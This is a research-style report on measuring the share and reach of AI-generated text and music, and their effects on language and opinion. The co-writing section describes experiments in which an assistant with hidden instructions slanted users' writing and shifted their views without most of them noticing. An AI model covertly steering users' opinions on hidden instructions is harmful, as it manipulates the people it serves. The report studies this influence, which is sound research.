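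The finding is good evidence that policies have not visibly held back AI use. It is weaker evidence that they have no effect, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counted as having a policy throughout, even though many of its papers came out earlier. The method also could not distinguish polishing, which nearly all the journals that require disclosure permit, from text an LLM had composed. A policy that persuaded authors to write their own drafts and use LLMs only for grammar might hardly change the estimate.

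Policies don't seem to have produced many disclosures either. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. If about 70% of all the papers also appeared in journals with a policy, authors were no more likely to disclose when a policy applied. With only 76 disclosures, though, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret authors' failure to disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules or may fear that colleagues will think less of their work. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville rejects their description of nondisclosure as a "cautious approach". "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Glynn also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure, because nobody has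 defined where it ends. Under such an exemption, two authors who used an LLM in the same way could honestly disagree about whether to report it.

Existing disclosures of AI use are probably a skewed sample. Kousha and Thelwall cite a finding that 80% of acknowledgements of ChatGPT in papers concern editing and proofreading. Authors may use ChatGPT mainly for these tasks, or they may be more willing to admit to them than to having an LLM write their discussion section.

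### Texts with a recorded history

AITDNA, a collection of English essays and scientific texts, uses writing logs instead of writers' accounts to determine who wrote what. To build it, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (*'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, 2026) had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every insertion, deletion, prompt and LLM response. Each person wrote one text alone and three with an LLM, which could continue the text or revise a selected passage. The writer could accept or reject each result. From the logs, the researchers worked out whether each token in the finished text came from the person, the LLM or both, as when an LLM corrects a human phrase.

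Visokay and colleagues compared detectors on 353 of these texts, 95 written by people alone and 258 written with an LLM. In the median co-written text, the LLM had produced 77% of the tokens. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary writing, because the standard instructions required participants to use the LLM and gave them ten minutes to write roughly 400 words.

The average text in the collection had about 460 words and switched between human and AI wording 23 times, or roughly once every 20 words. A reader could not have divided such a text into a human part and an AI part, and neither could a detector that scores passages of several hundred words.

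Because the logs give the true proportions, they show how much an AI share depends on the threshold.

| Tokens that must come from the LLM for a text to count as AI | Texts that count as AI |
|---|---|
| Any | 73% |
| At least 50% | 59% |
| At least 77% | 37% |

The top row is 258 of 353 texts. The bottom row follows from the median, since half of the co-written texts, or 129, lie at or above it. The middle row comes from the F1 score that Dycke and colleagues report for a program that labels every text as AI. If p is the share of texts that really count as AI, that program's F1 score is 2p ÷ (1 + p). The score is 0.743 at the 50% threshold, so p is 0.59.

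The texts are the same in every row. A newspaper could accurately report that AI wrote about three-quarters of the collection or about a third of it, depending on which definition it stated.

The choice of detector has an even larger effect. The open Pangram model flagged 243 of the 258 co-written texts (94%), including all 88 (34%) that Binoculars flagged. Leaving aside any false positives among the 95 human texts, Pangram's flags would put the AI share of all 353 texts at 69%, and Binoculars' flags would put it at 25%.

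Pangram is certainly better at detecting that an LLM took part, but that does not make it the better detector for every purpose. The Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the LLM had produced less than a quarter of the tokens, which would be mistakes for someone looking for texts written mostly by AI. Binoculars made the opposite mistake and flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters AI.

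Even a perfect count of AI-generated tokens wouldn't show whose ideas a text contains. Dycke and colleagues therefore used the recorded prompts to test detectors against two rules of the kind a university might set. The first allowed a sentence written by an LLM only if the writer had asked for help with language. The second prohibited such a sentence if it answered the prompt directly or contained a key idea or argument. An LLM applied the rules, and its decisions closely matched those of two researchers on a sample of 70 sentences.

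| What the detector had to find | Acceptable sentences wrongly flagged by GPTZero | Acceptable sentences wrongly flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences worded mostly by the LLM | 18% | 34% |
| LLM sentences that did more than polish | 54% | 60% |
| LLM sentences that supplied a key idea or direct answer | 50% | 56% |

Some of GPTZero's errors are sentences it declined to classify, which the researchers counted as mistakes. Even so, both products did far worse when the question was about ideas or intentions. They recognised LLM wording no less accurately than before, but the rules allowed some of it, and the products couldn't tell which wording was allowed. A university that permits polishing but forbids borrowed arguments therefore can't use either product to enforce that distinction.

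### Does approving a text keep the writer in control?

One reply is that none of this matters much as long as a person approves the result. A politician who reads a speechwriter's draft, changes what is wrong and agrees with the rest has still decided what to say. Publishers take a similar view when they refuse to list AI systems as authors and hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper.

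However, an author who signs a text without reading it is fully responsible for it, even without having shaped any of it. The reply therefore also depends on the assumption that people who do read the text judge it by views they would have held anyway. Experiments can test this assumption by giving writers suggestions that favor one side of an issue.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word or ignore them. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when helping one group and that it is bad when helping the other.

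Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Compared with the unassisted group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Participants' answers in a later survey also shifted. Among people who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, but the task took about six minutes.

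Every participant had the complete control that the reply requires, because no suggestion entered a post unless the writer accepted it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the LLM. The LLM wrote more than three-quarters of the post for only one person in ten, so a measure that counted only mostly AI-written posts would have missed nearly everyone whose writing the LLM might have influenced.

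Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts. The assistant had more influence on people who finished in under 160 seconds, as one would expect if some of them accepted suggestions to save time. But it also clearly influenced people who took four to six minutes.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant or its influence on them. Its suggestions struck 30% of participants as unbalanced when it argued against their own view, and 10% when it argued for it. Only about a fifth of the people who disagreed with the assistant, and a third of those who agreed with it, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. This seriously weakens the case for treating approval as a safeguard, because people can't correct for a slant they haven't noticed.

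The experiment has limits. Jakesch and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have fixed opinions, and 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the assigned side. Everyday assistants are presumably less one-sided on most subjects. Participants took the survey soon after writing, so it didn't measure whether their new opinions lasted. Some may also have wanted to sound consistent with what they had just written.

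A newer study from Naaman's group at Cornell University, which also ran the first experiment, used subjects on which people tend to have firmer opinions than on the merits of social media. They included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. The study's two preregistered experiments had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position.

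Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the shift occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference. If reading a suggestion can change someone's mind, a writer can reject all of an LLM's suggestions and publish a text with an AI share of zero, but still argue something different because of what they read.

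Suggestions can also influence style. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts with more stock phrases, and the mood of the suggestions carried over into their writing. Some of that text would look more like an LLM's even if a person had typed every word.

A defender of approval could answer that colleagues, editors and books also influence writers, and nobody says that a writer who learns from a colleague has lost control. This is a fair objection to treating every shift in opinion as a loss of control, since a good suggestion might remind someone of a fact they had overlooked and rightly change their mind. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, partly because the slant appeared from the first sentence and did not grow as participants read more arguments.

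The comparison with colleagues also fails at scale, because a million writers have many different colleagues, whose leanings partly cancel out, but may all use the same few assistants. If each writer is one-tenth more likely to take a certain position, nobody would notice it in any single text, but the balance of positions across all the texts would shift substantially. The experiments don't show that commercial assistants have this effect, but they do show that writers' approval of the text wouldn't prevent it.

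### What a measure of human control would have to record

A measure of control would need a record of how people made a text, covering each of the four contributions.

| Contribution | What to record | What the record could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The writer's position and main points before using an LLM, and every prompt | Ideas the writer got from an LLM earlier |
| Evidence | Where each source, figure and calculation came from, and who checked it | Whether the check was careful |
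| Wording | Each insertion and deletion, and whether a person or an LLM made it | LLM text that someone retyped from another screen |
| Final approval | Every suggestion shown, including rejected ones, and what the writer changed | Whether a suggestion changed the writer's mind |

The AITDNA editor already records the wording in this way, along with the prompts. The prompts are especially useful because they distinguish cases that look alike in the finished text. "Translate my conclusion" and "write me a conclusion" could produce the same paragraph, but the LLM decides what to conclude only in the second case.

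Keystroke logs are easy to get around. Dycke and colleagues collected 452 texts and kept 362 after quality checks, which removed any text with a passage of more than 60 characters pasted in from elsewhere. They describe this rule as stricter than necessary, so many of the discarded texts may have been honest. The rule also wouldn't catch a student who retypes an LLM's answer. A detector could flag that essay even though the log would show a person typing every word, so it is more useful to have both kinds of evidence. People who volunteer to have their keystrokes recorded may also write differently from those who don't.

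The last gap in the table is the hardest to close, because no log records what a writer would have said without the LLM. Jakesch and colleagues could estimate this only by comparing randomly assigned groups. A writing assistant's developer could do the same by switching off suggestions for a random sample of consenting users and comparing the opinions in texts written with and without suggestions. If 60% of posts written with suggestions supported a policy and 50% of those written without them did, the suggestions would have raised support by ten percentage points. The comparison would not identify which writers had changed their position, and the writers might not know.

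## Does AI-generated work reach an audience?

AI-generated work seems to make up a much smaller share of what people read and hear than of what gets published, but few organisations have measured both. The clearest case is the music streaming service Deezer, where fully AI-generated tracks make up about half of new uploads but only 1% to 3% of plays. For web pages and newspapers, researchers have to infer attention from links, search results and circulation. Studies of published work also leave out chatbot answers, which many people read every day.

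### Links as a stand-in for readers

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank search results, scores a site by the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend there.

Suppose the web consists of three sites. Site A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. In the long run, a surfer who follows links at random spends 40% of the time on A, 20% on B and 40% on C. A has only one incoming link, but it scores as high as C because the surfer always goes from C to A. A link from a high-scoring site is therefore worth more than one from a low-scoring site. In the full calculation, the surfer also sometimes jumps to a random site, to avoid getting stuck on one with no outgoing links.

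Visokay and colleagues used PageRank to divide websites into six groups. The best-connected group includes Yahoo, Harvard University and the *Financial Times*. The two least connected groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. This table shows each group's share of pages and of the surfer's time across all the years of the study.

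| Group of sites | Share of pages | Share of surfer's time | Pages with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Second | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Third to fifth | 52.7% | 38.4% | Between 13.2% and 27.5% |
| Least connected | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

Based on these figures, AI text would make up roughly 16% to 21% of what the surfer meets, compared with 24% when every page counts equally. The share weighted by the surfer's time would be 15.8% if the third to fifth groups were all at 13.2%, and 21.3% if they were all at 27.5%. This assumes that popular and obscure sites within a group have the same AI share. Weighting by links doesn't lower the share by much, because the surfer still spends a fifth of the time on the least connected sites.

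The two least connected groups account for 78.8% of the rise in AI text between December 2021 and August 2026. This is weak evidence that AI text is accumulating on pages few people visit, because these groups also hold 70.5% of all pages and would have produced most of the rise even if the AI share had grown equally in every group. The AI share grew faster in these two groups, by 24 percentage points, but it also grew by 16 points across the other four.

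Detector errors don't explain the gap between the groups. On older English-language pages, the open Pangram model falsely flagged 7.9% of pages from the best-connected sites and 2.7% from the least connected, so an uncorrected count would understate the gap.

PageRank is still a poor measure of readership. It relies on links made by site owners rather than readers, so a site can score highly because thousands of other sites credit its software. That is probably why WordPress.org and Mozilla are in the top group. Someone who finds a restaurant through a map app follows no link that Common Crawl records. Every page on a site also falls into the same group, however many people read it. The archive leaves out apps, pages behind logins and many of the big social media platforms, where people do much of their reading.

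### Search results and chatbot citations

Search rankings are closer to what people see. In June 2025 the marketing agency Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms. Surfer, a commercial detector, classified 14% of the English articles among them as mostly AI-generated, according to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*. Among articles in first place, the share was 7%. Graphite also asked ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity about 1,000 questions on the same subjects, and 18% of the articles each cited were AI-generated.

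The true shares are probably lower. In Graphite's tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-generated ones. Correcting for those rates lowers the overall share in Google's results from 14% to about 10%, the share in first place from 7% to about 3%, and the share of chatbot citations from 18% to about 14%.

About half of new articles were AI-generated at the time, but Google's results include many pages from before ChatGPT. Comparing AI's share of new articles with its share of search results can therefore overstate how many AI-generated articles search engines filter out. If 60 of every 100 ranking articles were that old and 14 of the other 40 were AI-generated, AI's share of the newer ones would be 35%, much closer to its share of all new articles. A fair comparison would need the publication dates of the ranking articles.

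Graphite also looked at search terms that returned both AI-generated and human-written articles, and compared one of each chosen at random. The human-written article tended to rank higher. Older and better-known sites may have both more human writing and better rankings, so this doesn't show that Google penalises text for being AI-generated. Graphite sells advice on search visibility, so it has an interest in the subject, and its figures are about a year and a half old.

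He, Govindan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bing. In 2025 they searched for 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow and collected the top 20 results for each. At least 13.6% of the sites they could classify consisted mostly of LLM-written prose, compared with at least 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site, but if these sites were scattered randomly among the results, they would need to make up only one result in 19 to reach that share.

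### Newspapers large and small

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell and colleagues, covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in total.

Most of the AI text was in smaller papers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at the rest. If each group got half of all newspaper reading, the attention-weighted share would be 5.5%. Nobody knows the real split, because the circulation figures date mostly from 2019, exist for only about half of the articles and count printed copies. If each newspaper counts equally, the gap narrows, with shares of 5.0% for the large papers and 8.5% for the smaller ones. A few large papers that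 use AI heavily but publish relatively little could explain why the large papers' share is higher by this measure.

Articles with few readers can still have influence. Many local papers serve places with hardly any other reporting, so readers have few other ways to check a story. Russell and colleagues found that flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, but only 8% of those in English, so the national average is far too low for people who read local news in Spanish. A test on machine-translated articles suggested that translation alone doesn't explain the gap.

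On the other hand, much of this text is about subjects like the weather, so many people could read it without changing their opinions. Weather reports scored highest for signs of AI, while articles about war and crime scored much lower. Advance Publications, which owns several widely read local sites, used AI in 81% of its weather coverage.

AI-generated text reaches a large and influential audience through newspaper opinion pages. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 4.5% of recent ones, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same papers. The contributors of flagged pieces included senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel laureates. People read opinion pages for someone's judgement, and a flag doesn't mean the LLM supplied it. Over the whole period from August 2022,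 pieces flagged as mixed outnumbered those flagged as fully AI-generated by about eight to one, and politicians had staff to draft their articles long before LLMs existed.

Readers can seldom tell when a newspaper has used AI. In a manual check of 200 articles flagged for AI use, only seven disclosed it. A search of 200 newspapers' websites found 12 with a public policy allowing AI, two with one banning it and 186 with no public policy.

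The audit ended in September 2025, when AI use on the opinion pages was still rising, so current shares are probably higher. Search ranking is again the best available clue to how much attention AI-generated articles get. In Graphite's study, Surfer classified 4.7% of the articles that ranked for news searches as more than 90% AI-generated, one of the lowest figures among the ten categories. Surfer's false-positive rate is around 4%, so many of those classifications may be wrong.

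### Music with few listeners

Deezer has run its own detector since January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By November 2025, these tracks made up 34% of uploads and about 0.5% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. They first passed half of daily uploads in July 2026, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* ("more than half of the tracks submitted each day are generated"). In October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, but they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

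AI tracks get 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, but that overstates their human audience. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning bots played them, compared with 8% of all streams on Deezer. If 85% are fraudulent, people account for only 1.5 to 4.5 of the 10 to 30 AI-track streams in every 1,000. About 920 of the 1,000 are genuine, so AI tracks get roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of real listening. The share could be higher if the fraud rate has fallen since 2025.

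Uploading music for bots to play can be profitable because of how streaming services pay musicians. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Spotify, Apple Music and several others use a pro rata model, in which an artist with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the money. If a pool of €1 million covers 100 million streams and a fraudster's bots generate 2 million of them, the fraudster collects €20,000. The pool is finite, as WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out, so that money comes from everyone else.

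Spreading fake plays across thousands of tracks probably makes the fraud harder to notice, and AI makes the tracks almost free to produce. Deezer refuses to pay for streams it identifies as fake. But as long as some fraud succeeds, the number of uploads will depend at least partly on how profitable fraud is, rather than on how many people want to hear AI music. AI tracks can therefore reduce musicians' income even if nobody listens to them.

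Low listening figures on Deezer aren't a reliable measure of demand either. The company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, editorial playlists and charts, so users mostly have to find them themselves. Uploads are also all new, while people can stream anything from the past century. Most new tracks by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too, so it would be fairer to compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded in the same month. Belfiore reports that Deezer also plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for months. That would lower AI's share of the catalogue without changing what people listen to.

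All of these figures depend on detecting AI music from the sound. Many music generators produce a compressed version of a track and then expand it into a full waveform. The expansion can leave faint, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum, which a program can learn to recognise from examples. Deezer's detector covers the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and the company can add others once it has samples of their output. It has also worked on detecting music from generators it has no samples from.

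The detector counts only fully AI-generated music. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026). A recording of a person singing an AI-written melody would probably count as human-made.

AI music gets little listening time, but many people have it in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey covering eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

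The 57% is compatible with a very low share of listening. If one track in 200 is AI-generated, 57% of people with 170 randomly chosen tracks will have at least one AI track. Detection errors also add up across a collection. If a detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in 1,000, about 16% of people with 170 human-made tracks would appear to have AI music. Still, these subscribers built their playlists on other services, which may promote AI tracks that Deezer would hold back. The low share on Deezer may therefore not apply elsewhere. As of April 2026, Deezer was the only streaming platform that labelled AI music and published such figures, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026).

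### Video, images and books

For video, images and books, AI's share of attention is unknown, and its share of output is much less certain than for text or music. A video can combine real footage with an AI-generated voice and a script polished by an LLM, so researchers would have to decide which part counts. The same image can appear on thousands of pages and in private messages that no archive holds. For books, a count of titles is an especially misleading measure of readership because it gives a novel that sells a million copies the same weight as one that sells none.

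The companies that distribute AI-generated work have data that would show whether people abandon it sooner than human work, which sales and view counts can't show. Video platforms record how long people watch, and Amazon pays authors in its Kindle Unlimited subscription service by the number of pages subscribers read.

### Answers that nobody publishes

AI-generated work's low share of attention today may not last. On the best-connected websites, AI text has grown from at most a few percent of pages to 11.6% in under five years. Listening to AI music could also catch up with uploads if the music improves or more platforms recommend it. Search results are a partial counterexample. AI's share of the articles in Google's results was 12% in Graphite's 2024 study and 14% a year later, but Graphite used a different detector each time, so even that small increase may not be real.

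Private reading is the larger gap in the evidence. About half of American adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. Each chatbot answer is AI-generated text that probably has at least one reader, but almost none of these answers appear in web archives, newspapers or libraries. Many people also read AI text in the summaries that search engines now put above their results. In Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), about six in ten participants visited a search page with such a summary within a month. The study tracked only web browsers on registered personal devices, so it missed chatbot apps and work computers.

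Leaving out the time people spend reading chatbot answers could greatly change an attention-weighted AI share. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day reading articles, of which AI wrote a tenth, and 10 minutes reading chatbot answers. Counting only the articles gives an AI share of 10%. Including the answers raises it to 13 minutes out of 40, or about a third. The answers count as AI-generated even though people wrote most of the articles that ChatGPT cites, because the LLM writes the sentences that its users read.

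People who read AI-generated answers don't necessarily believe them. A survey cited by Axios found that 20% of users considered AI search summaries extremely or very useful, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Chatbot users also choose what to ask, so the time they spend reading answers is not directly comparable with time spent on feed content they didn't choose.

AI-written pages that nobody visits can also reach people through chatbots. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes simulations by Graphite, which asked LLMs questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best. Graphite turned their answers into articles and gave them to the models as sources for the next round. Over successive rounds, the models became more likely to recommend the same things. Companies already publish pages in the hope that chatbots will cite them, so this feedback loop is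 plausible, but a simulation can't show how often it happens in real searches.

### What the platforms could measure

Platforms already hold much of the missing evidence in their records of what people open, play and finish. To estimate the share of attention that goes to AI-generated work, they would need to run a detector with known error rates on a random sample of works and weight each work by the attention it got.

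| Medium | AI share of output | AI share of attention | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web articles | About 50% of new English articles | Unknown; 14% of articles in Google results in 2025, before correction | Google's clicks, by publication date |
| American newspapers | 9% of articles in summer 2025 | Unknown; 1.7% of articles at papers with a large circulation | Publishers' reading time per article |
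| Music on Deezer | About 50% of new tracks | 1% to 3% of streams, most of them probably fraudulent | Genuine streams by upload date, including from Spotify and Apple Music |
| Video and images | No settled estimate | Unknown | Viewing time on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram |
| Books | No settled estimate | Unknown | Amazon's sales and pages read |
| Chatbot answers | All | Unknown | Reading time in chatbots and on search summaries |

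These records would show how much attention AI-generated work gets, but not whether people or algorithms chose it. To separate the two, Deezer could allow AI tracks, without labels, into the recommendations of a random sample of consenting users and compare how often those users skip AI tracks and similar human tracks. If they skipped both equally often, the low listening figures would mostly reflect Deezer's policy, but if they skipped the AI tracks far more, lack of demand would be the better explanation.

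Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to introduce a switch that removes fully AI-generated music from search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence of what listeners want than an Ipsos poll in which 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter such music out.

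## Does AI writing change what people say and believe?

The AI-generated share of text is a useful warning only if the feared effects grow along with it. They may not, because AI text could fill the web without changing anyone, or change people who rarely read it. So far the clearest effects are on vocabulary and on the reference lists of scientific papers. There is some evidence that AI makes writing more similar and more cheerful, but much less evidence on whether it changes what people believe.

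### AI vocabulary in speech

Someone who says "delve" in an unscripted conversation is using their own vocabulary, whereas an LLM may have put the word in a paper. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The study has since grown to 737,083 hours of talk, up to April 2026. A program trained on human ratings removed episodes that sounded scripted.

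The researchers identified the words ChatGPT favours by having GPT models edit older texts and comparing word frequencies before and after. They then estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had never existed. For "delve", they combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighting them so that their combined use matched the use of "delve" over time before ChatGPT's release. If that combination predicts "delve" in 100 of every 10,000 episodes and the word appears in 144, the estimated effect is a 44% increase.

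That was the actual estimate for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier months as false release dates, they found no such rise.

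They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

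*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms hardly changed. But "crucial" and "realm" became less common, and the rise in "delve" could have been chance. The rise in "align" may be partly due to people talking about aligning AI with human values.

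Anderson and colleagues also point out that many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so LLMs may only have sped up an ordinary change. The larger study accounts for earlier trends, and its experiment rules this explanation out because it randomly assigned the word each person saw. But the experiment lasted only minutes, so it can't show how long people keep using a borrowed word.

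### Avoiding AI words

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped, ending 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 35% below it in the general sample. The use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

Scientists had begun avoiding some of the same words in writing. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked words in the abstracts of 1.3 million arXiv papers. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Other researchers attributed the fall to GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta reply that it began before that model's release in May 2024. They are probably right that GPT-4o did not start the decline, but newer models could still explain much of what followed, since Yakura and colleagues found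 that these models use "delve" far less.

Authors who avoid a marker word may still be writing with AI. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four such words, it used them less often, so an author can reduce the best-known signs of AI writing with one line of instructions.

These findings suggest that an AI share can miss some of AI's influence on language. A podcast guest who picks up "meticulous" from ChatGPT can pass it on to listeners who have never used a chatbot, yet the conversation's AI share is zero because people spoke every word.

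When people imitate or avoid words common in AI writing, they also change the human baseline that word-count estimates depend on. Suppose a marker word used to appear in 10% of papers, appears in 60% of AI-assisted ones, and now appears in 30% of all papers. If human use of the word hasn't changed, the AI-assisted share is (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 40%. If people have picked up the word and now use it in 15% of the papers they write without AI, the true share is 33%. If they avoid it and use it in only 5%, the share is 45%.

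For the scientific literature of 2024, people imitating AI writing was probably a minor source of error in estimates of AI use. "Delves" became roughly 30 times as common in MDPI articles between 2021 and 2024, while "delve" became less than 50% more common in science podcasts. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) found another sign that AI tools caused most of the change. Of the 2026 abstracts that contained a newly popular word, 7.3% also contained a plain older verb for "examine", compared with 12.7% of the rest. Authors who picked up new words one at a time would be more likely to mix them with their old ones. The pattern looks more like whole abstracts written in a new style, although some authors may have learned to write that way themselves.

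Use of "delve" also fell while AI text on the web was growing quickly, so the effect doesn't simply rise with the AI share. People borrow words from each other all the time, and the effect in the picture game was about as large as in conversations between people, so borrowing a word isn't in itself a loss of influence. Speakers also dropped "delve" once it had a reputation.

Unusually, millions of people are borrowing from the same few systems, mostly without noticing. "Delve" was easy to drop because researchers and journalists had made it famous. A slanted assumption would be harder to spot, and the co-writing experiments suggest that chatbots can pass those on too. But the podcast studies measured words, so they provide no evidence of a similar shift in beliefs.

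### Sameness, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text on the web. For each of 33 monthly samples of new English-language sites, they calculated the amount of AI text and a measure of each feared effect, then checked whether each measure correlated with that amount.

| Feared effect | Measure | Correlation with AI text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
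| Ideas become more alike | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| More false claims | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | No |
| Individual styles disappear | Three-letter sequences that pages share | 0.24 | No |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
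| More padding | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | No |

Most of the Americans they surveyed believed in all six effects, and 83% thought that individual writing styles were disappearing.

A correlation across months is weak evidence of cause, because anything else that changed steadily after 2022 would also correlate with the amount of AI text. Comparing the pages directly helps. Pages with AI text scored 0.070 for similarity to one another, against 0.053 for other pages, and about twice as high for positive tone. But subject matter could explain some of this. If plumbers and dentists use LLMs more than bloggers do, pages with AI text would be more alike and more positive even if people had written them.

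The similarity scores also imply that AI writing currently makes web pages only slightly more similar overall. If an AI page and a human page are as different as two human pages, only pairs of AI pages raise the average similarity. When 35% of pages are AI-written, these pairs make up 12% of all pairs and raise the average by about 4%. When 70% are, they make up 49% and raise it by about 16%. Under this assumption, doubling the AI share quadruples the effect.

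The fears that the test didn't support could still be true. With only 33 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true one anywhere from −0.11 to 0.54. Styles could therefore be converging as strongly as meanings, and shared three-letter sequences are a crude measure of style. To test accuracy, 50 people each checked claims from five pages, but that is fewer than eight pages per month of data, too few to detect anything but a large change. The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues found far more invented claims in flagged articles.

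Experiments also point to some loss of variety. A review of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, cited in *Doom Researching* (2026), found that using AI made people's ideas slightly more alike, though the effect was weaker in open-ended tasks than in narrowly defined ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that extensive LLM use led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer, though this doesn't prove that the writers' own views became neutral. LLMs also changed the meaning of older essays even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

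The effect depends on how people use AI. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) had LLMs write in the style of particular news outlets. This can widen the range of meanings in the news, but within a topic, the AI articles were more uniform and slightly more positive than human ones, and contained fewer names and numbers.

Some convergence is welcome in science, where LLMs help authors overcome a language barrier. This help probably explains why Holzwarth and colleagues found that the vocabulary of papers from English-speaking countries and from other countries was becoming more similar.

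But the language barrier can't explain everything, because the style of Korean abstracts has changed too. Lee found a formal verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" in 21.4% of Korean abstracts from 2026, compared with an expected 5.3%, while plain expressions such as "look into" fell to a quarter of their expected level. Most of these authors were presumably writing in their first language. Signs of translated Korean became rarer over the same period, so translation from English doesn't seem to be the cause. The more formal style may be only a change of fashion.

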